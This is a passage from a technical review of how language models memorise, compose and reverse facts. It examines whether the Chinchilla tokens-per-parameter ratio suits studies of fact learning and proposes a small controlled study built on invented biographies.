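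Larger models also learned more from each exposure in a quite different task, producing the identifier of the right web page. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on this task, and a model with 4 billion parameters was as accurate on 32 million pages as one with 1.7 billion was on 8 million.

For released models, whose exposure to each fact is unknown, *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) measured what share of a pool of knowledge the models could produce under repeated questioning. The share rose from 27.3% at 8 billion parameters to 36.9% at 70 billion, but only to 39.0% at 405 billion.

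### Combining two facts

If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. A model that has stored the first two facts may still fail to produce the third without writing out the steps. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied how a model learns to make this kind of inference. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and many of the conclusions that follow from pairs of them, and tested it on conclusions they had left out.

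When the training data had 7.2 inferred facts for every stated one, the model got over 99% of its training facts right after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, it had never scored above 9.2% on new conclusions. It came close to 100% on these only after about 50 times as many steps, a delay like the one in grokking on arithmetic. These step counts work out to about 23 passes through the training data to memorise it, and over 1,000 to draw new conclusions reliably.

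The delay depended on the ratio of inferred to stated facts. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new conclusions before it had finished memorising. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not change the number of passes it needed. Larger models needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same.

The ratio matters because it changes how much storage a rule saves. A model that learns everything by rote has to store 8.2 facts for each stated fact when the ratio is 7.2, and 19 when the ratio is 18. A model that uses the rule needs at most two copies of each stated fact. Weight decay should therefore favour the rule, as in arithmetic, and stronger weight decay did shorten the delay.

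The model had enough capacity to memorise every conclusion, so a lack of space cannot have forced it to switch to applying the rule. The answers in the training set contain about 3.4 million bits, and the model's layers, with about 57 million parameters, could store over 100 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

The model needs two copies of a fact because it looks up the two steps of an inference in different layers. Wang, Yue and colleagues found this by swapping internal states between inputs to see which ones affected the answer. The lower layers looked up Barack's wife, and the upper layers then looked up Michelle's birth year. The upper layers can't use facts stored in the lower layers, so they need their own copy. Training produces that copy only for facts that have served as the second step of some inference.

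This explains where composition still failed. The researchers had kept 5% of the stated facts out of all the training conclusions. Even after 2 million steps, the model could not combine any of these facts. When the first four layers and the last four shared the same parameters, it slowly learned to do so. (Looped models, which also reuse their layers, were likewise better at combining facts.)

Comparisons did not have this problem, because the model looked up both facts at the same time in the same layers. To work out which of two people is older, for example, it needed only one copy of each age. After long training, it could compare people whose ages had never appeared in any training comparison. In a harder version, the text left out some people's ages and gave only a sample of comparisons involving them. The model still got 99.3% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

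In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on inferences that chain together two, three or four facts. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, while the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. Ordering the training data as a curriculum reduced the amount needed but did not eliminate the problem. For this kind of inference, a model's depth matters separately from its number of parameters.

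In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that, after long training, a larger model can be worse at inferring missing facts. They trained models of many sizes on networks of facts, including 310,116 from the database Freebase. The models then had to pick missing facts from ten options, which required learning, without being told, which relations imply others. Every model trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size, so all sizes saw the facts equally often. Larger models always fitted the training facts better, but when training was long, loss on the missing facts fell with size and then rose again. Earlier checkpoints of the larger models could match the best result.

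The smallest model that reached the best result needed about 124 more parameters for each additional bit of complexity in the network, or 0.008 bits per parameter. This figure is not directly comparable to the 2 bits per parameter for storage, because Wang, Tan and colleagues counted the uncertainty of a random walk through the network, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted the information needed to write the facts down.

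Differences between the two studies may explain why long training hurt large models in one but was essential in the other. The tasks differ, since Wang, Yue and colleagues' questions name both relations to follow. "Long" may also mean different things. Most of the runs behind the 0.008 figure lasted 10,000 steps of 1,024 examples. On the Freebase facts that would be about 33 passes, not far beyond the point where the eight-layer transformer had memorised the facts but not yet generalised. Further training might therefore have improved the large models' results, though real facts may follow rules too loosely for that.

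### Facts in reverse

A model can learn that A is B but be unable to say that B is A. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. Given the description, the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, named the person 96.7% of the time. Given the name, it produced the description 0.1% of the time. For facts that the training text had stated with the name first, it produced the description from the name 50.0% of the time and the name from the description 0.0% of the time.

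Models trained on facts with the name first gave the right name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on a larger dataset or on other facts that appeared in both orders. The 30 paraphrases did not help because they all kept the original order. However, models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

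The same effect is weaker for real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem remains even with trillions of training tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which many facts are rare and may never appear in the other order.

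Models may fail to reverse a fact because they do not understand how "father" relates to "son", or because they can only retrieve facts in the order they read them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on small invented families. For 500 of the families, they left out one direction of each relation, so a model might read that A is the father of B but never that B is the son of A.

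When asked who the son of A is, the best models answered B over 95% of the time. The training text never stated this fact, but it mentioned A before B, which is the same order as in the question and answer. The models scored far lower on questions that gave B and asked for A. The gap was about as large for symmetric relations such as "friend", which mean the same in both directions, so confusion about what a relation means cannot explain it. There was no gap for jobs, which the text gave in both orders.

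How a model is trained therefore matters more for reversed questions than its size. Zhu and colleagues found that a diffusion model, which does not produce text from left to right, had no disadvantage on these questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which trains partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. Golovneva and colleagues greatly improved reversed recall in the usual kind of model by training it on every text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact.

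A model that reads in both directions can still fail to answer questions about facts it was trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. It learned to predict a birth city from the state printed next to it instead of from the person's name, and then failed most questions that gave only a name.

### Learning the rule and keeping the facts

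Zhu and colleagues also show that learning a rule can require different conditions from applying it to stored facts. To test the rule on its own, they put a fact about new people in the prompt and asked the model to complete its inverse. For a 12-layer model trained on ten versions of each family's text, accuracy stayed near zero up to 2,000 training families and then rose abruptly to over 95%.

As the number of families grew further, the models became worse at inferring facts about people from their training data. At 200,000 families, accuracy on these questions was below 5%. The models had learned the rule but had too many people to memorise. Adding layers restored much of the accuracy.

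Two-layer models trained on more than 10,000 families showed the same split. They completed about 85% of the inverses when the fact was in the prompt, but almost none when they had to recall it. A 12-layer model trained on 20,000 families learned the rule after about 20 passes, before it could apply the rule to the people in its training data. Generalising came before memorising, the opposite of the usual order in grokking.

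With 10,000 families, accuracy on inverse relations also rose with the number of versions of each family's text, from 13.5% with one version to 30.2% with three, 66.6% with five and 95.0% with ten. Some of this gain could come from the extra text rather than the variety, since each version adds to the training text in each pass. Most of the results come from single runs, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. Rules that combine facts needed more examples. Accuracy on grandfathers was near zero with 50,000 families and 47.6% with 100,000.

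### Size, steps or variety

The most important factor depends on the test.

| Test | What matters most | Larger model | More steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the training sentence | Number and spacing of exposures | Stores more per exposure | Help if the fact recurs, otherwise allow forgetting |
| Answering in a new wording | Varied wording and sentence order | Little help without variety | Little help without variety |
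| Combining two stored facts | Many worked conclusions, then long training | Needs fewer steps; depth allows longer chains | Essential when worked conclusions are few |
| Answering in reverse order | Both orders in the text, or a different way of training | No clear help | No clear help |

The evidence is strongest that varied training text helps models carry facts over to new wordings, because Allen-Zhu and Li changed only the text and traced the effect to where the model stored the facts. The evidence for long training is narrower because it comes from small models trained for hundreds of passes over exact, artificial rules, and most facts on the web appear fewer times than that in training.

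Size is the hardest factor to rank, because few experiments vary it together with exposures and wording. Wei and colleagues come closest, but they tested only two sizes. Their results suggest that a larger model makes better use of varied text and also memorises a single wording more readily.

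## Whether the Chinchilla ratio suits studies of facts

Lv and colleagues, like others, use 20 tokens per parameter as the reference for how long to train models of different sizes. This ratio works reasonably well for comparing average loss across sizes, but it suits studies of facts poorly because a run of that length includes too few facts, repeated too few times, for a model to come near its storage limit. If the list of facts stays the same, larger models also train on each fact more often.

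### The case for a common ratio

If every model trains on the same amount of text, the larger ones stop further short of what they could achieve. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters and one with a billion both train on 2 billion tokens. By the corrected loss formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, limited size accounts for 0.80 nats of the smaller model's avoidable loss and limited text for 0.83. For the larger model, the figures are 0.36 and 0.83. Most of the larger model's avoidable loss comes from short training, so a researcher who compared the two would underrate the benefit of size. If the larger model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, limited size and limited text would contribute about equally to its avoidable loss.

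Using a common ratio also stops researchers from choosing a training length for each model size after seeing the results, and makes studies easier to compare. But the ratio's balance between model size and amount of training text holds only for average loss.

### How firm the figure of 20 is

The best ratio stays constant only if the exponents α and β in the loss formula are equal. It is then

D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

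Schaeffer and colleagues point out that, for α near 0.35, a ratio of 20 then requires B to be about 2.85 times A. The best ratio is sensitive to these constants, and would rise to about 26 if B were 10% higher.

If the exponents differ, the ratio scales with compute C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). For every tenfold increase in compute, it rises by 25% with the rounded exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, but falls by about 6% with the corrected ones.

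To check the original fit, Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover the data from a published figure in which the colour of each dot showed the loss of a training run. They extracted 245 runs and left out five extreme ones, in which the models were trained on very little text for their size. This refit brought the ratio back to about 20, but including the five runs raised it to 25.6.

They also objected to the original margin of error. Hoffmann and colleagues had given the exponent for the best model size as between 0.454 and 0.455. Establishing a range that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had run just over 400. The fitting program had stopped too early, which caused this error as well. With realistic margins, the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 operations or more. *Automated High-Precision Extraction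 and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data from the figure and also found an interval more than forty times wider than the published one, around an exponent of about 0.50.

Other data give different ratios. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best ratio was about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter at every budget and for every method of selecting the text. Two teams disagree about the same collection of runs, known as Farseer. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that the best model size grows as the square root of compute, which keeps the ratio constant, but Videau and colleagues find that the ratio falls as compute grows. At 2 × 10^25 operations, ten times beyond the range of the data, their formula gives a ratio of 20 to 40, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 380.

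Most of this uncertainty concerns very large models. For a model with a few hundred million parameters, the best ratio for loss is probably between about 10 and 40 training tokens per parameter.

### Knowledge questions favour larger models

Roberts and colleagues tested whether the best split of compute depends on what a model has to learn. They chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, these are enough to train models of about 224 million to 5 billion parameters. At each budget they trained models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that every run used about the same amount of compute. The sizes ranged from 40 million to 8 billion parameters.

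They then measured the loss on the correct answers to tests of knowledge and of code. The knowledge tests included trivia, exam questions, and reading-comprehension questions without the passages that contained the answers. For each test and budget, they fitted a parabola to the loss at different model sizes and took the size at its lowest point as the best.

For a given compute budget, the best model size on every knowledge test was larger than Meta's published scaling law for Llama 3 predicts from loss on general text, while on every code test it was better to train a smaller model on more text. The researchers formed this hypothesis on one set of tests and confirmed it on another. For knowledge, the difference was largest at the lower compute budgets, which are the ones available to a small study.

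The training mixture could have caused this, since 58% of the text came from documents rich in facts and only 20% from code. At the smallest budget, the researchers therefore varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to over 80%, training 16 models on each mixture. Increasing the share of either kind of text raised the best size for that kind of test. But at equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than code, and its best size rose faster as the share grew. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress. (They could afford this test at only one budget, and the results for knowledge were noisier than those for code.)

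The best model size for general loss also depends on which text researchers use to measure it. Roberts and colleagues compared two collections of web pages with The Stack, a collection of code. At the smallest budget, some mixtures gave a best size nearly 50% larger on web text than on code. With the usual mixture, the difference was over 30%, and still over 10% at the three largest budgets. With compute fixed, the number of tokens per parameter falls with the square of model size, so a model 50% larger than one that gets 20 tokens per parameter would get only about 9.

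These results show that size is valuable for knowledge. Doubling a model's size at a fixed compute budget halves the number of times it is trained on each fact, yet the larger model could still score higher on these tests. That fits the evidence that larger models store more from each exposure. But the results don't establish that studies of facts should use even shorter training, because a compute-optimal run is the one that reaches a given loss with the least compute, and it can end long before the model has stored all it can.

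### How many facts a run at the ratio can teach

A short calculation shows how far such a run is from filling a model. Take 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, all of them invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. At about 80 tokens each, there is room for 25 million biographies. If each person appears 100 times, the text covers 250,000 people. At 55 bits per person, that is about 14 million bits, or 0.14 bits for each parameter. In general,

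bits presented per parameter = (tokens per parameter × share of fact text × bits per fact) / (tokens per fact × exposures)

where a whole biography counts as one fact. For this run it gives 20 × 1 × 55 / (80 × 100) = 0.14.

Allen-Zhu and Li's best models stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures, so this model would have room for about seven times as many people. The next table compares how much information different runs present with how much models of that kind could store.

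| Tokens per parameter | Share of fact text | Exposures | Bits presented per parameter | Bits a parameter could store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100 | 0.14 | about 1 |
| 20 | 10% | 100 | 0.014 | at most about 1 |
| 20 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.014 | about 2 |
| 145 | 100% | 100 | 1 | about 1 |
| 2,900 | 100% | 1,000 | 2 | about 2 |

Filling a model to 2 bits per parameter therefore takes about 145 times as much text as the ratio allows. Allen-Zhu and Li's run on a million people confirms this scale, since its 86 billion tokens come to more than 3,000 per parameter for a model just large enough to store the facts about everyone.

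Cutting the number of exposures does not solve the problem. With 14 exposures, a training run at the Chinchilla ratio could present about 1 bit per parameter, but the model would store very little of it. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models memorised almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes. Shorter text helps only if it carries more bits per token. A bare 12-token sentence carrying 8 bits gives 0.13 bits per parameter at 100 exposures, about the same as a biography.

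A model trained at the Chinchilla ratio therefore sees each fact too few times to come close to filling its capacity, so its failure to recall facts doesn't measure that capacity. The exact figures depend on the kind of fact, but changing the ratio from 20 tokens per parameter to 10 or 40 would make little difference to a gap this large.

### Size and exposures rise together

The ratio causes a different problem when every model learns the same list of facts. Suppose the list is 100,000 biographies and the models train on nothing else. A model with 10 million parameters gets 200 million tokens, enough to repeat each biography about 25 times. The number of repetitions rises to 250 for a model with 100 million parameters and 2,500 for one with a billion. Recall would probably climb from near zero in the smallest model to near perfect in the largest. The smallest model has enough capacity, since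 at 2 bits per parameter it could hold over three times as much information as the list contains. Its training may have ended during the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues found, but on a graph its low recall would look like a lack of capacity.

A researcher can avoid this by making the list longer for larger models, so that exposures stay the same. Every model then has 0.14 bits to learn per parameter, and none comes near its limit.

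Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analyse the same difficulty for loss. When every run has k tokens per parameter and the two exponents are equal, the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs then determine only the sum A + B/k^α. A large effect of model size with a small effect of the amount of text fits the runs as well as the reverse, but the two imply very different losses at any other ratio. In practice the exponents are only nearly equal, so the runs could separate the two effects, but the estimates would have very wide margins of error.

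Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, they predicted the losses of other models better from designs that varied model size and amount of text independently than from designs built on fixed ratios of text to size. Of the 24 published designs they checked, 13 had too narrow a range of ratios to separate the effects of size and text well, including three that used a single ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues' original experiments, which produced the figure of 20, used ratios from 0.04 to 341, a more than sufficient range.

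### Forecasting loss and recall from small runs

Researchers also value the ratio because holding it fixed lets them extrapolate results from small models to large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show that loss follows a scaling law even in models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, but only after extensive tuning. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings per model size, they could see no law. With 64 it was clear, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the loss of larger models.

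Small models are harder to tune than large ones. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Without careful tuning, small models will look worse than they are, and size will seem to matter more than it does. Similarly, Basareh and colleagues' models had to be much wider to store facts when they tuned fewer settings.

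Versions of the Chinchilla formula that fit the same training runs about equally well can give very different predictions for larger runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extrapolated each version, at 20 tokens per parameter, to 300 times the largest compute budget in the data. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this difference arose because the usual fitting procedure had missed the best fit. But on artificial data, the predictions of two fits within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of 75.

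Forecasting how well a model recalls facts also requires predicting recall from loss. Lourie and colleagues assume, based on earlier work, that models with the same loss and the same training data have the same abilities. Roberts and colleagues found that the best model size for a given compute budget differs between knowledge and code, which would not happen if this assumption were exactly true.

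Recall can also jump suddenly with model size, so small models may score near zero and show no trend to extend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted accuracy on standard tests to within 3 percentage points on average, for runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. However, its fits left out every run that scored less than 5 points above guessing.

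*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how to use those weak runs. Its method gives the models hints of varying strength, so that even small ones get some answers right, and then extrapolates from how scores change with both hint strength and compute. The method used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict how a model with a thousand times the compute would score on school mathematics problems. The prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low.

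Hints may work less well for facts. They help when a small model has part of an ability that an ordinary test cannot detect. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the loss on the biographies changed abruptly at the threshold, as recall did, so models below it had stored almost nothing for a hint to bring out.

### Forecasting which passages a model will memorise

It is harder to predict which particular items a large model will store. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, using Pythia models, which all trained on the same text in the same order. They counted a sequence as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They used smaller models and early versions of the 12-billion-parameter model to predict what that model would memorise by the end of training.

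In the table, precision is the share of sequences predicted to be memorised that the large model did memorise. Recall is the share of the large model's memorised sequences that were correctly predicted.

| Predictor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12 billion, 16% of the way through training | 91.8% | 50.0% |
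| 12 billion, 86% of the way through | 94.3% | 91.6% |

A large model will almost certainly memorise any sequence that a small one does, and it may also memorise sequences that the small one does not. Long training did not remove this difference. Every model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is 25 per parameter for the largest and over 4,000 for the smallest, yet the smallest memorised only a fifth of the sequences that the largest did.

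Biderman and colleagues suggested putting sensitive text early in training, so that an early version of the model would give warning of memorisation. This relied on a finding that when a model sees a text does not affect whether it memorises it. According to *Position*, which Biderman also co-wrote, later studies with better methods found that models are more likely to memorise text they see later. An early test could therefore be misleading about the finished model. *Position* describes the original problem of forecasting memorisation as still open in 2026.

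Newer methods use more than whether a smaller model memorised the same text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) breaks down how the loss on a sequence changes over training and across a model's parameters. In Pythia models, this breakdown predicted memorisation better than the loss alone, especially in larger models and early in training. But it requires checkpoints from the large model's training, so researchers can't use it to forecast a run before it starts.

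*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) forecasts memorisation in models that have already trained on general text, before they train further on a new collection. Its classifier uses measurements such as how improbable a passage is under the model and how much a single update on that passage would lower the loss. It learns from one completed run which measurements go with memorisation.

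They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on a million passages, seeing each passage once. They then used a classifier that had learned from the smallest model to predict which passages the largest would memorise. Given one passage that the largest model memorised and one that it did not, the classifier rated the memorised one higher 96.5% of the time for web text and 90.9% for code, but only 73.4% for chatbot conversations. The largest model also memorised 93% to 95% of what the smallest memorised, much as in Pythia.

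The amount memorised was also fairly predictable. Models with ten times as many parameters memorised about 2.5 times as many conversations, 2.7 times as many passages of code and 6.8 times as many passages of web text. These estimates come from only five model sizes, and the margins of error for code and conversations are wide.

This success does not answer Biderman and colleagues' question, because the classifier needs measurements from a large model that has already had its general training. The classifier also predicts exact continuations of 50 tokens, and a model can store a fact without being able to reproduce any particular passage that states it.

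## How to design a small controlled study of fact learning

A run at the Chinchilla ratio is a reasonable starting point for a small study because it takes little compute and other researchers can compare it with their own runs. It can't separate the effects of model size, exposures and training length, so the study also needs runs that vary each of these on its own.

### The baseline run

Suppose the model has 137 million parameters, like the smallest one Lv and colleagues trained, and trains on 2.74 billion tokens. A tenth of those tokens come from biographies of invented people like Anya. The rest come from filler, ordinary web pages that never mention those people. At 80 tokens per biography and 100 exposures per person, the data can cover about 34,000 people.

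A name takes about 12 bits to encode in a population this small, so each person accounts for about 60 bits. That makes 2 million bits in all, or 0.015 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store over 130 times as much. With batches of 262,144 tokens, the run takes about 10,500 steps, and each person appears about once every 105 steps.

One hundred exposures is a sensible level. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) uses it as the standard for comparing model designs, as the earlier work with Li recommended. It also fits the results of *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), which used a setup close to this baseline. Their model had 42.5 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens, of which 7.2% were biographies of 20,000 people. The people were split into nine groups by how often they appeared, from 1 to 256 times. The model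 rarely learned facts it saw eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures.

The baseline model should therefore recall many of its facts, and the run can test whether it can also use them in new wordings and inferences. The run cannot measure capacity, because the model stays far below its limit. If recall is poor, the run also cannot show whether more exposures, less filler between them or more parameters would have helped.

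### Changing one cause at a time

The table lists five sets of runs, or arms, and the confound that each one removes.

| What varies | Settings | What stays the same | Confound removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 34, 69, 137, 274 and 549 million parameters | Text, steps, 100 exposures | Larger models seeing each fact more often |
| Exposures | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, in one run | Size, steps, share of biographies | More exposures bringing more training of every kind |
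| Filler | 2.74, 5.49 and 10.97 billion tokens in total | Size, facts, 100 exposures | Longer runs repeating each fact more often |
| Number of people | 8,500, 34,000, 68,000 and 136,000 | Size, steps, 100 exposures | Extra facts bringing extra steps |
| Load near capacity | 174,000, 354,000 and 538,000 people | 10 million parameters, 1,000 exposures | Short training passing for a full model |

**Model size.** Every model trains on the same text in the same order. If the largest model instead trained at the Chinchilla ratio, and a tenth of its text were still about the same people, it would see each person 400 times.

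In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) similarly inserted test questions into web text between 4 and 144 times and compared accuracy on these and on questions they had left out. When all models trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 percentage points at 124 million parameters and by 20 at 1.6 billion. When the amount of text grew with model size at the Chinchilla ratio, the gains showed no clear pattern, because a larger model remembers more but extra text makes it forget more.

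Their results also show why a study should avoid scores near the maximum. With 144 copies, every model trained at the ratio got about 96% of the inserted questions right. Larger models did better on questions they had not seen, so the gain from the copies seemed to shrink as models grew.

**Exposures.** You can test all six exposure levels in one run by dividing about 32,600 people into equal groups, one per level. Biographies still make up a tenth of the text, and all groups have the same model, training steps and filler text. One risk is that the people who appear often help the model learn about those who appear rarely, as the "celebrities" did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The baseline provides a check, since its recall at 100 exposures should fall between this run's recall at 80 and at 160.

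If the runs at other sizes also use these groups, the results can show how many fewer exposures a larger model needs to reach the same recall. Lu and Zhang used a measure of this kind to compare training in 4-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. On the web mixture, the 4-bit models needed 1.52 times as many exposures to match the recall of the 16-bit models, although their loss on web text was only about 2% higher.

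**Filler.** Within a run of fixed length, a fact with more exposures also takes up a larger share of the text. Adding filler lowers that share without changing the number of exposures. In the longest run, each person still appears 100 times, but biographies make up only 2.5% of the text and the gap between appearances grows to about 420 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that, in a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no detectable effect at 15 times that amount.

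A second version of the longest run can test whether the gaps between exposures matter. It places all of a person's exposures within one quarter of the run, chosen at random for each person, which brings the gap back to 105 steps. If overwriting between exposures is the problem, the model should do better on people whose exposures fall in the last quarter than on people whose exposures span the whole run. Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly, so the result is hard to predict.

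This arm should also include the 34-million-parameter model. A rough extrapolation from Gu and colleagues' results puts the threshold frequency at one appearance per 40 million tokens for this model and one per 200 million for the 137-million-parameter model. The frequency in these runs falls from one per 27 million tokens to one per 110 million, so it should drop below the threshold only for the smaller model.

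**Number of people.** Biographies of the added people replace filler text, so the run stays the same length and each person appears as often as before. With 136,000 people, biographies make up 40% of the text but still contain less than 0.06 bits per parameter. If recall falls as people are added, lack of storage capacity cannot be the reason.

The number of training steps can easily grow with the number of facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a study of further training on false facts, used from 100 to 10,000 facts, with 100 documents for each. At four documents per step, one pass through the documents would take 2,500 steps for 100 facts and 250,000 for 10,000.

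A small model is easier to load with facts to near its capacity. Filling the 137-million-parameter model to 2 bits per parameter would take about 420 billion tokens of biographies. A 10-million-parameter model needs only 28 billion, about 2,800 per parameter, and three quarters of the baseline's compute. This smaller model should train only on biographies and have a small vocabulary, so that the embedding table does not take up most of its parameters.

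The three populations contain about 1, 2 and 3 bits per parameter, or capacity fractions of about 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the model stores about 10 million bits of the first population and about 20 million of each of the other two, it has probably reached its limit. If the stored bits are still rising when the last run ends, the model needed more training.

Together, these runs take about 27 times the compute of the baseline. With three seeds for each, the total is about one and a half times the compute needed to train a single 1-billion-parameter model at the Chinchilla ratio, excluding tuning runs.

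### Keeping other knowledge out

If the facts are invented, the researcher can count exactly how many times the model sees each one in training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that it is hard to estimate how common a real fact is in a modern training set, even with full access to the text. It uses facts about made-up things, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari.

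Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies use real employers, and a model can learn facts about these from web pages, such as that Meta is based in Menlo Park. A study that uses web text as filler should therefore invent the employers and their headquarters too.

The researcher should also search the filler for the invented names. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this for two passages, one about a real drummer and one about an invented person. They found the drummer's name four times in 2.5 billion tokens and did not find the invented name.

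For real documents, the search must cover longer stretches of text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for overlaps of 40 words or more and replaced 156 of their candidate documents. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, substituting chosen documents for some of the original text. Because they substituted text rather than adding it, both models trained for the same number of steps.

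### Withheld facts as a baseline

The same program should generate several thousand extra people, and that many should be chosen at random and withheld from training. A model can learn that a birthplace is one of 200 cities and guess right 0.5% of the time, so its score on the withheld people shows how much of its apparent recall comes from guessing.

The study needs withheld biographies as well as a model that never trained on any, because training on some biographies can also improve a model's predictions of others. Banaei and colleagues paired 7,814 documents with others of similar source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which of each pair went into training. Training on a scientific paper raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 0.0232 nats more than that of its withheld partner. But the withheld papers also gained 0.0421 nats, because the model had trained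 on similar papers. Without the withheld papers, the measured gain would have included both effects, and most of it would have come from learning about scientific papers in general.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use untrained text in a similar way, with a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

memorisation = (change on trained text) − (change on untrained text)

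Both changes are in log-probability, measured from just before the model trains on the text. Suppose that over some stretch of training, the values in the trained people's biographies become 20 bits more predictable, and the values in the withheld people's biographies become 5 bits more predictable. The 5 bits come from learning what kinds of values to expect, so the model has memorised the other 15. This assumes that the two groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither, which random assignment makes likely.

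Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 14,300 training sequences, 2,000 sequences the models had not trained on, and 96 points in training. Because all Pythia models train on the same text in the same order, the study also tested the effect of size with exposure held fixed. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest model showed no detectable memorisation of a sequence after the step in which it trained on it.

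Models initially memorised most strongly when the learning rate was high, but by the end of training they retained most from the last batches, when it was low. A study should therefore spread each group's exposures evenly over the run, because otherwise a group that appears late will look easier to learn.

### Tuning, schedules and seeds

Each model size needs its own learning rate, because a rate that suits a small model can be too high for a large one. The researcher should choose the rate with one set of seeds and report results from different seeds. In Lu and Zhang's biography-only runs, 4-bit training needed 1.37 times as many exposures with the seeds they had used to choose the rate, and 1.27 times as many with new seeds.

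Each run length also needs its own complete learning-rate schedule. The halfway point of a long run is a poor substitute for a shorter run because the learning rate is still high there. Even the ranking of two methods can reverse near the end of the schedule. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared two ways of calculating updates, the better one took the lead only about 80% of the way through. In Lu and Zhang's runs on web text, the largest gap in recall between 4-bit and 16-bit training grew from 10 to 17 percentage points during the final fall in the learning rate.

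Detecting small differences also requires several seeds. Speck and Shepard trained 32 models with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens each, which is nearly the scale of the baseline here. They used eight seeds and four conditions, and in three of the conditions they replaced one row of text at step 200. Models with the same seed were identical until that step, so the researchers could compare them in pairs.

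Fifty steps after seeing a passage once, the models predicted it about 0.04 nats per token better than models that had not seen it, for all eight seeds. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. They calculated that the smallest effects they could have detected at that point were 0.025 nats per token for one passage and 0.079 for the other, so they could have missed a lasting effect of 0.04 for the second. Without the earlier test, they might have concluded that the models had never learned the passages.

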